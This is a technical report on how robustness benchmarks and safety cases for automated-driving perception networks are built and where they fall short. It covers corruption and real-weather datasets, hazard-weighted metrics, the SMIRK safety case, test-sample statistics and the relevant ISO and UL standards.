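*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at five severities each, to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded in clear daytime weather. The resulting 37,500 images keep their original labels. The main score is average precision (AP), averaged over all corruptions and severities. Dividing it by the AP on clean images gives the share of performance that remains. On these street scenes, which contain many small objects, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 to 12.2 AP, keeping 33% of its performance. It kept 60% on a collection of simpler everyday photographs.

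A much larger comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 detectors, on general photographs as well as street scenes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures has risen, but performance under corruption has not kept pace. The comparison scores each network on its worst corruption instead of its average across corruptions. The worst score may be slightly more informative, because Agnihotri and colleagues found that it correlated a little more strongly than the average with performance in real bad weather.

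Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for camera and lidar data, including weather, sensor faults, motion, deformed objects and poor alignment between the two sensors. They applied these to three driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo) and tested 24 detectors that draw 3D boxes around objects. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses two of the resulting benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

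The average precision in the table covers only cars on KITTI-C but ten classes on nuScenes-C, so only the drops can be compared between the two benchmarks.

| Detector | Sensors | Benchmark | Clean | Snow | Sensors misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | KITTI-C | 78.4 | 36.5 | – |
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | KITTI-C | 84.4 | 52.4 | – |
| Focals Conv | Lidar and camera | KITTI-C | 85.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |
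| PointPillars | Lidar | nuScenes-C | 27.7 | 27.6 | – |
| BEVFormer | Camera | nuScenes-C | 41.7 | 5.7 | – |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | nuScenes-C | 68.5 | 62.8 | 68.4 |

Detectors that rely on cameras alone suffered most. Adding a second sensor usually helps, but on KITTI-C, where snow affected both sensors, the camera-lidar detector Focals Conv did worse than PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar. The most damaging changes included both weather and errors in correcting for the car's own movement during a lidar scan. Those errors cut BEVFusion's score from 68.5 to 27.6.

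### Real fog, night, rain and snow

For *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool recorded several days of driving in Switzerland and selected 4,006 images, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. They withhold the labels of 2,000 images for testing. Each recording had only one of the four conditions, and they kept only the stretches where that condition was intense. They also drove each route in clear daytime weather and used GPS to pair every image with a clear view of roughly the same scene.

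People often cannot tell what a dark or foggy patch of a picture shows, so the annotators first labelled only what they recognised with certainty. They then corrected mistakes and filled gaps using the original video and a clear picture of the same scene. A separate mask records which pixels changed in this second step. The work took 3.3 hours per picture, or about 13,000 hours in total. BDD100K, a large American driving collection, used its ordinary labelling process for bad weather too, and according to Sakaridis and colleagues the resulting labels contain severe errors. Their own method is weaker for pedestrians, because the clear picture comes from a different drive and the annotators have only the video to show where somebody stood in the fog.

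Networks trained on clear-weather images did badly on ACDC. HRNet, a leading design at the time, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes but 35.3% on ACDC. Training on ACDC raised its ACDC score to 75.0%. The next table gives IoU in per cent for DeepLabv3+, another common network.

| Condition | All classes, trained on clear weather | All classes, trained on this condition | People only, trained on this condition |
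|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 53.5 |
| Night | 25.0 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 73.5 | 70.8 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 70.5 | 78.2 |

Night is the hardest condition by mIoU, which averages over all classes, but fog is the hardest for recognising people, probably because it removes contrast and distant people cover few pixels. A manufacturer of a pedestrian detector who looked only at mIoU would therefore prioritise night when fog is the bigger problem.

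Newer networks score higher than the early ones. *FRIEREN* (2025) starts from a model that scores 81.9% on Cityscapes and 61.9% on ACDC without training on ACDC, a drop of 20 points compared with HRNet's 45. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7% with labelled images from Cityscapes and unlabelled ones from ACDC, about what HRNet achieved with ACDC's labels. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress to large pretrained models. Darkness is still difficult, at least for small, fast networks. Those in *LiDSeg* (2026) scored 54.9–56.0% at night, their lowest result in any of the four conditions.

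ACDC's images were deliberately chosen to show intense conditions, so its scores are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The dataset also leaves out combinations such as rain at night. *BTSeg* (2023) uses a separate test set, ACG, which includes such combinations but has only 922 images.

### Unknown objects on the road

Fog changes how familiar objects look, whereas a mattress on a motorway is an unfamiliar object. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes can only label it as one of 19 classes, none of which fits. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether a system can at least flag such pixels as unfamiliar. Fishyscapes pastes objects such as cows and sofas into Cityscapes scenes, and also uses photographs of small obstacles that researchers placed on real roads. The pasted objects come with exact outlines, but a detector might react to traces of the pasting instead of the object.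 SegmentMeIfYouCan avoids this by using only real photographs, a few hundred in total, in which people outlined the unusual objects by hand. Collections of rare road scenes tend to be small because, as Dong and colleagues point out, such scenes are costly to record.

A common score for these tests is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester sets the alarm threshold so that the system flags 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects, then measures the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. Even a 1% rate means about 20,000 falsely flagged pixels in a picture of two million. Counting pixels can also hide a missed object. If a nearby mattress covers 9,600 pixels and a tyre further away covers 400, a system that flags the whole mattress and none of the tyre has detected 96% of the pixels but only half of the objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore scores whole objects as well as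 pixels.

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested both changed conditions and unknown objects. Its overall score was the harmonic mean of the two results, which is closer to the lower one when they differ widely, so an entrant could not make up for missing unknown objects by labelling rainy streets well.

### A pedestrian at 10 metres and one at 100 metres

Suppose a test contains ten pedestrians. Detector A misses only one, who is 10 metres ahead, and detector B misses only one, who is 100 metres ahead. Neither raises a false alarm, so both have a recall of 90% and an AP of 0.9.

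Now put the two detectors in cars that travel at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), take half a second to react and brake at 7 m/s²:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² / 14 ≈ 9.1 m

Car A has about a tenth of a second left to notice the pedestrian. At ten frames per second, that is one frame, and a miss probably means a collision. Car B has almost 11 seconds, or more than 100 further frames, so a miss matters only if the detector keeps making the same mistake, which is quite possible in thick snow.

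Segmentation scores give more weight to nearby objects because they cover more pixels, regardless of the danger involved. A person at 10 metres appears ten times as tall and wide as one at 100 metres, and so covers 100 times as many pixels. At 120 km/h the stopping distance is 96 metres, so the car must brake almost immediately to stop for the distant pedestrian, who contributes hardly anything to the IoU.

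Several metrics are meant to weight errors by their danger. The simplest assigns a weight to each zone around the car, with the highest weight directly ahead. It needs no model of how the car drives, but somebody has to choose the weights, and suitable weights would be very different at the two speeds above.

Another approach uses formal rules for safe driving, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define when a situation is dangerous. A miss is safety-critical if the objects' true positions make the situation dangerous but their perceived positions do not. In the reverse case, the car may brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist. The rules depend on assumptions about reaction times and braking. If the car in the example could brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it would need 12.8 metres to stop from 30 km/h. A miss at 12 metres would then be critical, while on a dry road the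 car would have about a third of a second to spare.

Planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how much perception errors change what the car would do. A planner, trained to imitate human drivers, predicts the car's next positions twice, once from the true objects and once from the detected ones:

PKL = Σ over time steps of KL(predictions from true objects ‖ predictions from detected objects)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In a nuScenes competition, PKL would have ranked the entries quite differently from mAP, and it agreed better with people's intuition about which errors are dangerous. But the ranking depends on the planner, so a manufacturer that uses a different planner may get a different ranking. For example, if the planner has learned to give little weight to pedestrians at the roadside, missing them has little effect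 on PKL. A safety case can use any of these metrics if it defends the choices behind them, including the choice in plain AP to count all misses equally.

### Does simulated fog cause the same errors as real fog?

Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with simulated fog, mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog according to its distance from the camera:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = exp(−β × distance)

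In the densest version, β is 0.02 per metre, so a pedestrian at 10 metres keeps 82% of the original contrast and one at 100 metres keeps 14%. Michaelis and colleagues found that this fog reduced Faster R-CNN's AP from 36.4 to 18.7. The fog in ImageNet-C covers objects equally regardless of distance. This may be one reason Agnihotri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between its effects and those of real fog.

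Even the more careful simulation, Foggy Cityscapes, covers only moderate fog. Its densest level, β = 0.02, corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, using meteorologists' usual definition of visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. The DENSE data set contains real fog with visibility of 20 to 100 metres, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), along with 1,500 recordings from a fog chamber. At a visibility of 20 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps only 22% of the contrast. Passing the densest level of Foggy Cityscapes is therefore no evidence of how a detector performs in such fog.

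Michaelis and colleagues conclude that results on their artificial corruptions predict performance in real bad weather. Their evidence is mixed. They retrained Faster R-CNN on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes a network rely less on texture, and compared AP on artificial corruptions with AP on real pictures from BDD100K:

| Training pictures | Cityscapes-C | Real snow | Real night |
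|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary and repainted | 17.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Repainted only | 14.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |

Training on both ordinary and repainted images improved every score, but it helped far more on the artificial test, Cityscapes-C, than on the real ones. Training on repainted images alone improved the Cityscapes-C score but clearly lowered the real scores, so a developer who relied on Cityscapes-C would have preferred the resulting detector to one trained on ordinary images.

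These comparisons use total scores, and two kinds of fog could produce equal scores while hiding different pedestrians. To compare the errors themselves, an engineer could add simulated fog to ACDC's clear pictures and test the same network on these and on the real foggy pictures of the same scenes. Buildings and road edges would allow a fairly direct comparison, but people and cars would have moved. The clear pictures also lack human labels, which is why *BTSeg* used another network to label them. ACDC's camera was outside the windscreen in clear weather and behind it in fog, so the glass would account for some of the difference.

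### Other cities, cameras and sensors

PointPillars lost more than half of its score in simulated snow on KITTI-C and almost nothing on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suspect that the nuScenes training data already contained bad weather. The lidar may also contribute, since *Robo3D* (2023) found that detectors trained on data from 64-beam lidars were less robust to snow and motion blur than those trained on the sparser nuScenes data. Either way, a result obtained with one sensor and one training set is weak evidence of how the same design will perform in another car.

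Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested whether OOD detection can compensate for such changes. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, all of designs that are old by now, and ran them on pictures from other places and cameras. For each pixel they measured how far the network's output *o* lies from the typical output for the predicted class:

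distance = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

Here μ and S are the mean and covariance of the outputs for training pixels that the network classified correctly. The system rejects a pixel if the distance is too large. A stricter limit should leave fewer errors but also fewer pixels with an answer. As an example of a safety requirement, the researchers demanded an error of at most 15%, measured as 1 − IoU, with answers for at least half of the pixels. The best network overall achieved the following:

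| Test pictures | IoU, all pixels (%) | Pixels answered at 15% error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, cities not used in training | 81.0 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 74.7 | 93.5 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 68.8 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3 | 0.1 |

On the American images, the system could meet the error limit only by rejecting nearly everything. Its network was not the best on Cityscapes. PSPNet scored 82.5% there but only 46.9% on the American images, so choosing a network by its Cityscapes score would have been a mistake for a car sold in America.

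The datasets differed in more than geography. Some BDD100K images do not face straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely, so part of the measured error is disagreement about labels. The experiment also favoured the detection method, because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which a moving car cannot do.

### A call for standard reporting

Studies of robustness in driving are hard to compare because they use different data, models and metrics. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes a common form of reporting. Researchers would report performance separately for each kind of weather, lighting, visibility and severity, and plot its decline as a curve instead of giving a single figure. They would also specify the training procedure, how the images were altered, the number of trials and the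 statistical uncertainty. Simulated driving would add measures more closely related to harm, such as collision and emergency braking rates.

A curve would be more useful in a safety case than an average. If a pedestrian detector met its required miss rate down to a visibility of 80 metres and failed below that, the manufacturer could exclude denser fog from the ODD. The proposal does not set pass marks, and it depends on testers measuring the conditions properly. Many driving datasets describe the weather with only a single word. In BDD100K, images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road, and Faster R-CNN, trained on clear weather, scored 27.6 AP on them, against 27.8 on clear images.

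## SMIRK: test results inside a published safety case

SMIRK is an experimental emergency-braking system for cars that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes with full force. A Swedish team from industry and research published the software, the data and the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The team believes this was the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. Readers can therefore trace a test result to the claim that a hazard is under control.

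### A narrow domain and two hazards

The team chose an easy ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or walks or runs in a straight line. Fog, snow and darkness are outside the ODD, so a score on weather-corrupted images would add almost nothing to this safety case. Robustness here means detecting upright pedestrians of any size, appearance or pose. SMIRK is not designed to detect people who sit or lie on the road.

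The team identified two potentially fatal hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but nobody in the car can do anything about ghost braking. This may explain why the requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians but allow only one false positive in 1,000 images.

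### How AMLAS organises the evidence

The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
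2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for the network's performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on data that the developers have not seen.
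6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the full system, test it there and monitor whether their assumptions hold in use.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a template for part of the safety argument, which engineers complete with their own claims and evidence. AMLAS does not set pass marks. It also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to show.

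### Simulated people and unfamiliar objects

The simulator had eight human figures. The team simulated 616 scripted encounters with each, varying speed, direction and distance, and recorded ten images per second. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects the car should not brake for. The developers trained the network on three of the figures. Engineers from another company verified it on 208,884 images, most of which showed three figures the developers had not used: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

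SMIRK also has an OOD detector, meant to prevent ghost braking. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction works worse on images unlike those in training, so if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. The team first fed in the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background masked the shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. SMIRK turns the detector off within 10 metres, where it proved unreliable, and an object rejected once stays rejected.

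The verification results for the main requirements were as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

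The last limit has two values because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences, but the team compared the results with 3%. SMIRK with its OOD detector therefore fails the written requirement, although the safety case records a pass. An acceptance criterion, the result that a system must reach, is only useful if it stays the same from the specification to the test report.

The network alone produced too many false positives to meet that limit, so SMIRK needed the OOD detector. The detector rejected every simple shape, but it also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. (One table in the safety case gives 2,972, which is the count for 80 metres.) Nearly all the additional misses involved the construction worker. Over all distances, misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The autoencoder's training data presumably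 included nobody like him. SMIRK does not brake for unfamiliar objects, which is the wrong response if the object is a road worker.

The team also reported results for slices of the data, such as running, distant or partly visible pedestrians. The slices for men, women and children contain only one human figure each, so they cannot show how well SMIRK detects men or women in general. The slice of people partly outside the picture is more informative, because a person stepping into the road may well be only partly in view at first. The network missed 16% of these people, and 22% with the OOD detector, far above the 7% that the requirement allows for nearby pedestrians overall.

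The team acknowledges many limitations. The simulated scenes hardly varied apart from the clouds, and all pedestrians had the same radar signature. Nobody systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would apply to a real car, and the team warns against using SMIRK in one. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of who contributed what.

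### From a score to a controlled hazard

A manufacturer might argue that its detector passed a robustness test and that the hazard of missed pedestrians is therefore under control. The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. The test covers the relevant conditions.
2. The metric tracks the hazard.
3. The sample is large and independent enough.
4. The tested version is the deployed one.
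5. The rest of the system behaves as assumed.

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, expressed the step from test to claim as an implication:

test result > target ⇒ probability of meeting the safety requirement in use > required value

They argue that the implication itself needs evidence. The test must be able to expose the relevant faults, its data must represent real use, the measurement must correlate with performance in use, and the result must extend to situations outside the sample. The problem is still open, and Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe gaps that engineers have to close before they can assure AI-based autonomous systems to the same standard as conventional ones (*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*).

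### Premise 1: the test covers the relevant conditions

A simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, so SMIRK's tests cannot include a situation that nobody thought of. The tests do not even cover the whole ODD. For example, the car was stationary in all the verification images, although emergency braking is needed only when the car is moving.

The best reply is to limit the claim to what the tests cover and show that coverage systematically. Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include. For its braking tests, the SMIRK team listed six features, including the pedestrian figure, its direction and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 of these and states that they cover every pair of values. That is impossible, because six pedestrian figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each test covers only one of them.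 The published tests cover 21 of the 30. For example, the child never walks straight towards the car. Counting situations this way reveals gaps that a total image count does not, but only for features that were listed.

Situation coverage also doesn't measure how often each situation occurs. Engineers need an operational profile for that, which gives the probability of each kind of input in use. With the OOD detector, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.13%. If 5% of the adults on a road looked like the worker and the rest like the businesswoman, the overall miss rate would be about 0.3%. Near roadworks, where the worker's share might be 90%, it would be about 3.4%. Reliability models based on an operational profile apply the same calculation to many small regions of the input space. For images, both the probability of each region and the network's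 failure rate there are hard to estimate because images can vary in so many ways.

A test can include the right condition and still not show why a network fails. Burton and colleagues examined ten sets of internal features that responded to the lower body in 80–85% of cases. When they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 street images from Munich, these features responded in only 5–25% of cases. Counting misses among partly hidden pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on particular body parts. Once testers know of it, they can add images in which parked cars or pushchairs hide people's legs.

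For conditions that vary by degree, testers can look for the point of failure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this for a road-sign detector. The tester adds more and more simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then checks whether the fog in the ODD stays below that level. In the paper's illustrative example, the detector fails above a level of 0.5. The manufacturer would still have to show how much real fog corresponds to 0.5.

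### Premise 2: the metric tracks the hazard

Two of SMIRK's metrics are flawed. If the network detects a distant child but draws the bounding box too small, the test records a false positive, even though braking would be the right reaction. The team also calculated the rate of correct detections by dividing by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a network that found every pedestrian would have scored only 96.3%.

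A manufacturer can answer this objection by starting from the hazard and deriving the metric from it. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, does this for a network that detects stop signs:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets the number of stop signs that it may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Dividing by the number of signs that it will meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing a single sign.
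3. The camera records each sign many times as the car approaches, so the system's designers determine how many detections the car needs before it reacts.
4. The car's speed and its braking on a bad road determine how far away it must detect the sign.

The network must therefore detect stop signs on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and position errors.

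This derivation connects the metric to the hazard, but the last step needs an assumption about how errors are distributed. Suppose the camera takes ten usable images of each sign and the network detects signs in 95% of images. If errors are independent, the chance of missing a sign in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the network fails on every image of one sign in 20, perhaps because those signs are dirty, the detection rate is still 95%, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20. Adding a requirement for whole encounters to the one for images would distinguish the two cases.

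### Premise 3: the sample is large and independent enough

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Failures do not rule out the claim, but they make it more expensive:

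| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans 30,000 trials, sees a failure and continues until the results look good enough has more than a 5% chance of passing a system that does not meet the requirement. If the developers repair the network after a failure, the count starts again because the network is new. A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

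Images from a video are not independent trials. Two taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same light and almost the same pose, so if the network misses the person in one, it will probably miss them in the other. In SMIRK's tests, the network alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of the images that showed one within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high.

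SMIRK's 202,712 verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 encounters, about 110 images each. Statisticians correct for such grouping with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. With a correlation of 0.5, SMIRK's images would be worth about 3,650 independent trials. If the results within an encounter were always the same, they would be worth 1,848.

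The right number also depends on the claim. Here are the bounds that a test of this size could support if it had produced no failures at all:

| What counts as a trial | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 202,712 | 1 in 68,000 |
| An encounter | 1,848 | 1 in 616 |
| A human figure | 3 | 63% |

As evidence that SMIRK works for people of every appearance, the tests are a sample of only three people, and more images of the same three would not enlarge it. Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume random trials, and the SMIRK team chose its encounters from a regular grid.

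The team could fairly reply that its requirement for five-image sequences already accounts for grouped errors, and that a simulator can easily produce new encounters. With more figures, and encounters drawn at random from an operational profile, a much larger simulated test could support a useful bound on failures in the simulator. Applying that bound to real roads would need separate evidence.

### Premise 4: the tested version is the deployed one

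Developers often test a network on a large computer and then compress it for the smaller one in the car. Paterson and colleagues give the example of software that stores the network's weights with fewer digits, which can reduce accuracy. They propose repeating the verification on the hardware the car will use. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component.

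In SMIRK, adding the OOD detector left the pedestrian network unchanged but multiplied the misses within 50 metres by almost 18. A result for the network alone would therefore have been poor evidence for the complete component.

If the developers learn which verification images the network failed on and retrain it in response, those images no longer test how it handles unseen inputs. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want testers to keep the verification data away from the developers. A manufacturer that updates its network every month would need a steady supply of new test data, or a test that reports only whether the network passed.

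### Premise 5: the rest of the system behaves as assumed

In the 25 simulated braking tests with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit two pedestrians. One started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had barely slowed when they collided. In the other collision, the car had slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. These two tests show that perfect perception does not prevent every collision, but both counted as passes because the requirement was only that the car should brake.

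SMIRK examines a camera image only after the radar has detected an object on a collision course, so the camera network's error rate excludes pedestrians the radar misses. SMIRK's hazard analysis also relies on the driver to brake when the system fails, but drivers may pay less attention once they trust the automation. Hawkins and colleagues want safety requirements to reflect this tendency.

No test of the network can settle these questions, and AMLAS does not claim that one can. Engineers write down their assumptions about the rest of the system, test the complete system in realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions in use. They also log the errors they expect from the network so that other parts of the system can compensate. For example, a tracking program can ignore a brief gap in detection, because pedestrians do not suddenly disappear. SMIRK's log includes difficulties with partly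 visible pedestrians and distant children. Some problems appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues report that a system for diagnosing prostate cancer could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard that the original analysis had not included.

### What the automotive standards require

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera's neural network works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian. Manufacturers must identify the conditions that trigger such failures and test the system in known hazardous scenarios. They must also search for unknown scenarios and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. A robustness benchmark mostly helps with the known scenarios. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

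ISO/PAS 8800 applies specifically to AI in road vehicles, and several of its requirements correspond to the premises above. According to Hawkins, developers must trace each safety requirement for the AI to a requirement for the larger system, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of failure. They must tell the designers of the larger system about any part of the input space where the AI does not meet its requirements. They must also assess how differences between the development computer and the vehicle's computer could affect safety.

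UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment and indicators that show whether the claims still hold in service. It prescribes no particular test or pass mark. SMIRK would fall outside its scope because a human drives the car.

### A proposal for a statistical certificate

These standards leave manufacturers to set and defend an acceptable failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set it instead. The authority would first set a maximum failure probability δ and a range ε of input changes that the system must withstand. The developer would then run a sampling test, which the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. The test needs no access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat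 it after every update.

The test starts with images that the network classifies correctly and applies random changes within ε to each. For every changed image, it records the highest confidence the network gives to a wrong answer. If these values are normally distributed, or can be transformed to be, the fitted curve gives the probability that a wrong answer exceeds a set confidence threshold. The test averages these probabilities over the images and adds a margin for sampling error. In earlier experiments with small aircraft networks, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%.

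Levy and Perl apply the proposal to an emergency-braking system. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. They set δ at aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The study is a proof of concept and does not report a measured failure rate for any braking system.

The choice of δ makes the test unworkable in this form. The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so even if the estimated failure rate is zero, the developer needs

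n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

images, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With δ = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that tested a million images per second would need 73,000 years. The simpler bound for trials without failures would require about 4.6 billion independent trials at the same confidence, still far more than any manufacturer could collect on real roads. The units do not match either, since δ is a rate per hour and the test measures a probability per changed image.

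A less extreme limit of δ = 0.001 would solve the sample-size problem, since the same formula then gives 2.3 million images. But the test would still leave out two kinds of failure that matter for pedestrian detection. Because it starts with images that the network classifies correctly, it does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in ordinary conditions. Levy and Perl also explicitly exclude OOD inputs and rely on a separate monitor to recognise them and bring the car to a safe state. SMIRK's OOD detector was such a monitor, and it caused most of the misses within 50 metres.

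## ISO/IEC 24029-3: a standard for the method of testing

Unlike Levy and Perl's proposal, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 leaves the acceptable failure rate to the developer and standardises only the testing method. It covers every kind of neural network, including those used for speech recognition and heart monitoring, and contains no test images, software or pass marks.

The standard is the third part of a series. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives background on existing methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which analyse a network mathematically. These end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023*, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods, which run the network on many inputs and count the outcomes.

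The public draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025). National standards bodies finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, according to the project page of Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*). In June ISO still offered only the draft, and the list of final drafts it circulated in July does not include Part 3 (ISO, 2026). Comments from the vote may still change the text.

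### The intended domain as the reference

The draft distinguishes in-domain robustness from OOD robustness. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions within the intended domain of use, such as outliers and rare events. OOD robustness concerns inputs from outside that domain, or the usual inputs in different proportions. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, background noise tests in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests OOD robustness. A group of speakers that is 80% male also tests OOD robustness if the intended speakers are half men and half women.

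The draft uses the intended domain, which is close to the ODD, as its reference, while most of the research literature uses the training data. Daytime snow that is covered by the specification but missing from the training data is therefore in-domain under the draft but OOD in the usual research sense.

The draft is not fully consistent about this. It also defines "distribution-shift robustness" relative to the training data and places it under in-domain robustness, alongside resistance to adversarial attacks. A change in the proportions of inputs could therefore come under either heading.

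Robustness can also come from what the draft calls organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator when the system detects unusual conditions. The developer may then test how well the system detects those conditions. On this reading, a car that misses pedestrians in fog but reliably hands control to the driver could count as robust. A safety case therefore has to specify whether the developer tested the detection of pedestrians or of unusual conditions, and whether the driver can take over in time.

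### Drops, direct tests and failure probabilities

The draft describes several methods, and three of them end in a pass or fail. The simplest measures how much performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. The system counts as robust if the drop is below a limit the developer set beforehand. The developer needs a metric that suits the task and correct labels for the data from both conditions. ISO recommends this method particularly for OOD robustness.

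If the developer understands a disturbance well enough to model it, the tester can test it directly by applying it to many inputs, checking each response against a rule and reporting the share that break it. For example, the rule may be that the output must not change when the tester rotates an image or adds noise. Such a test is cheap because it needs no labels, since it compares the network's answer only with its answer to the original image. However, a detector that misses a pedestrian in both the clear and the foggy picture still passes, because its answer has not changed.

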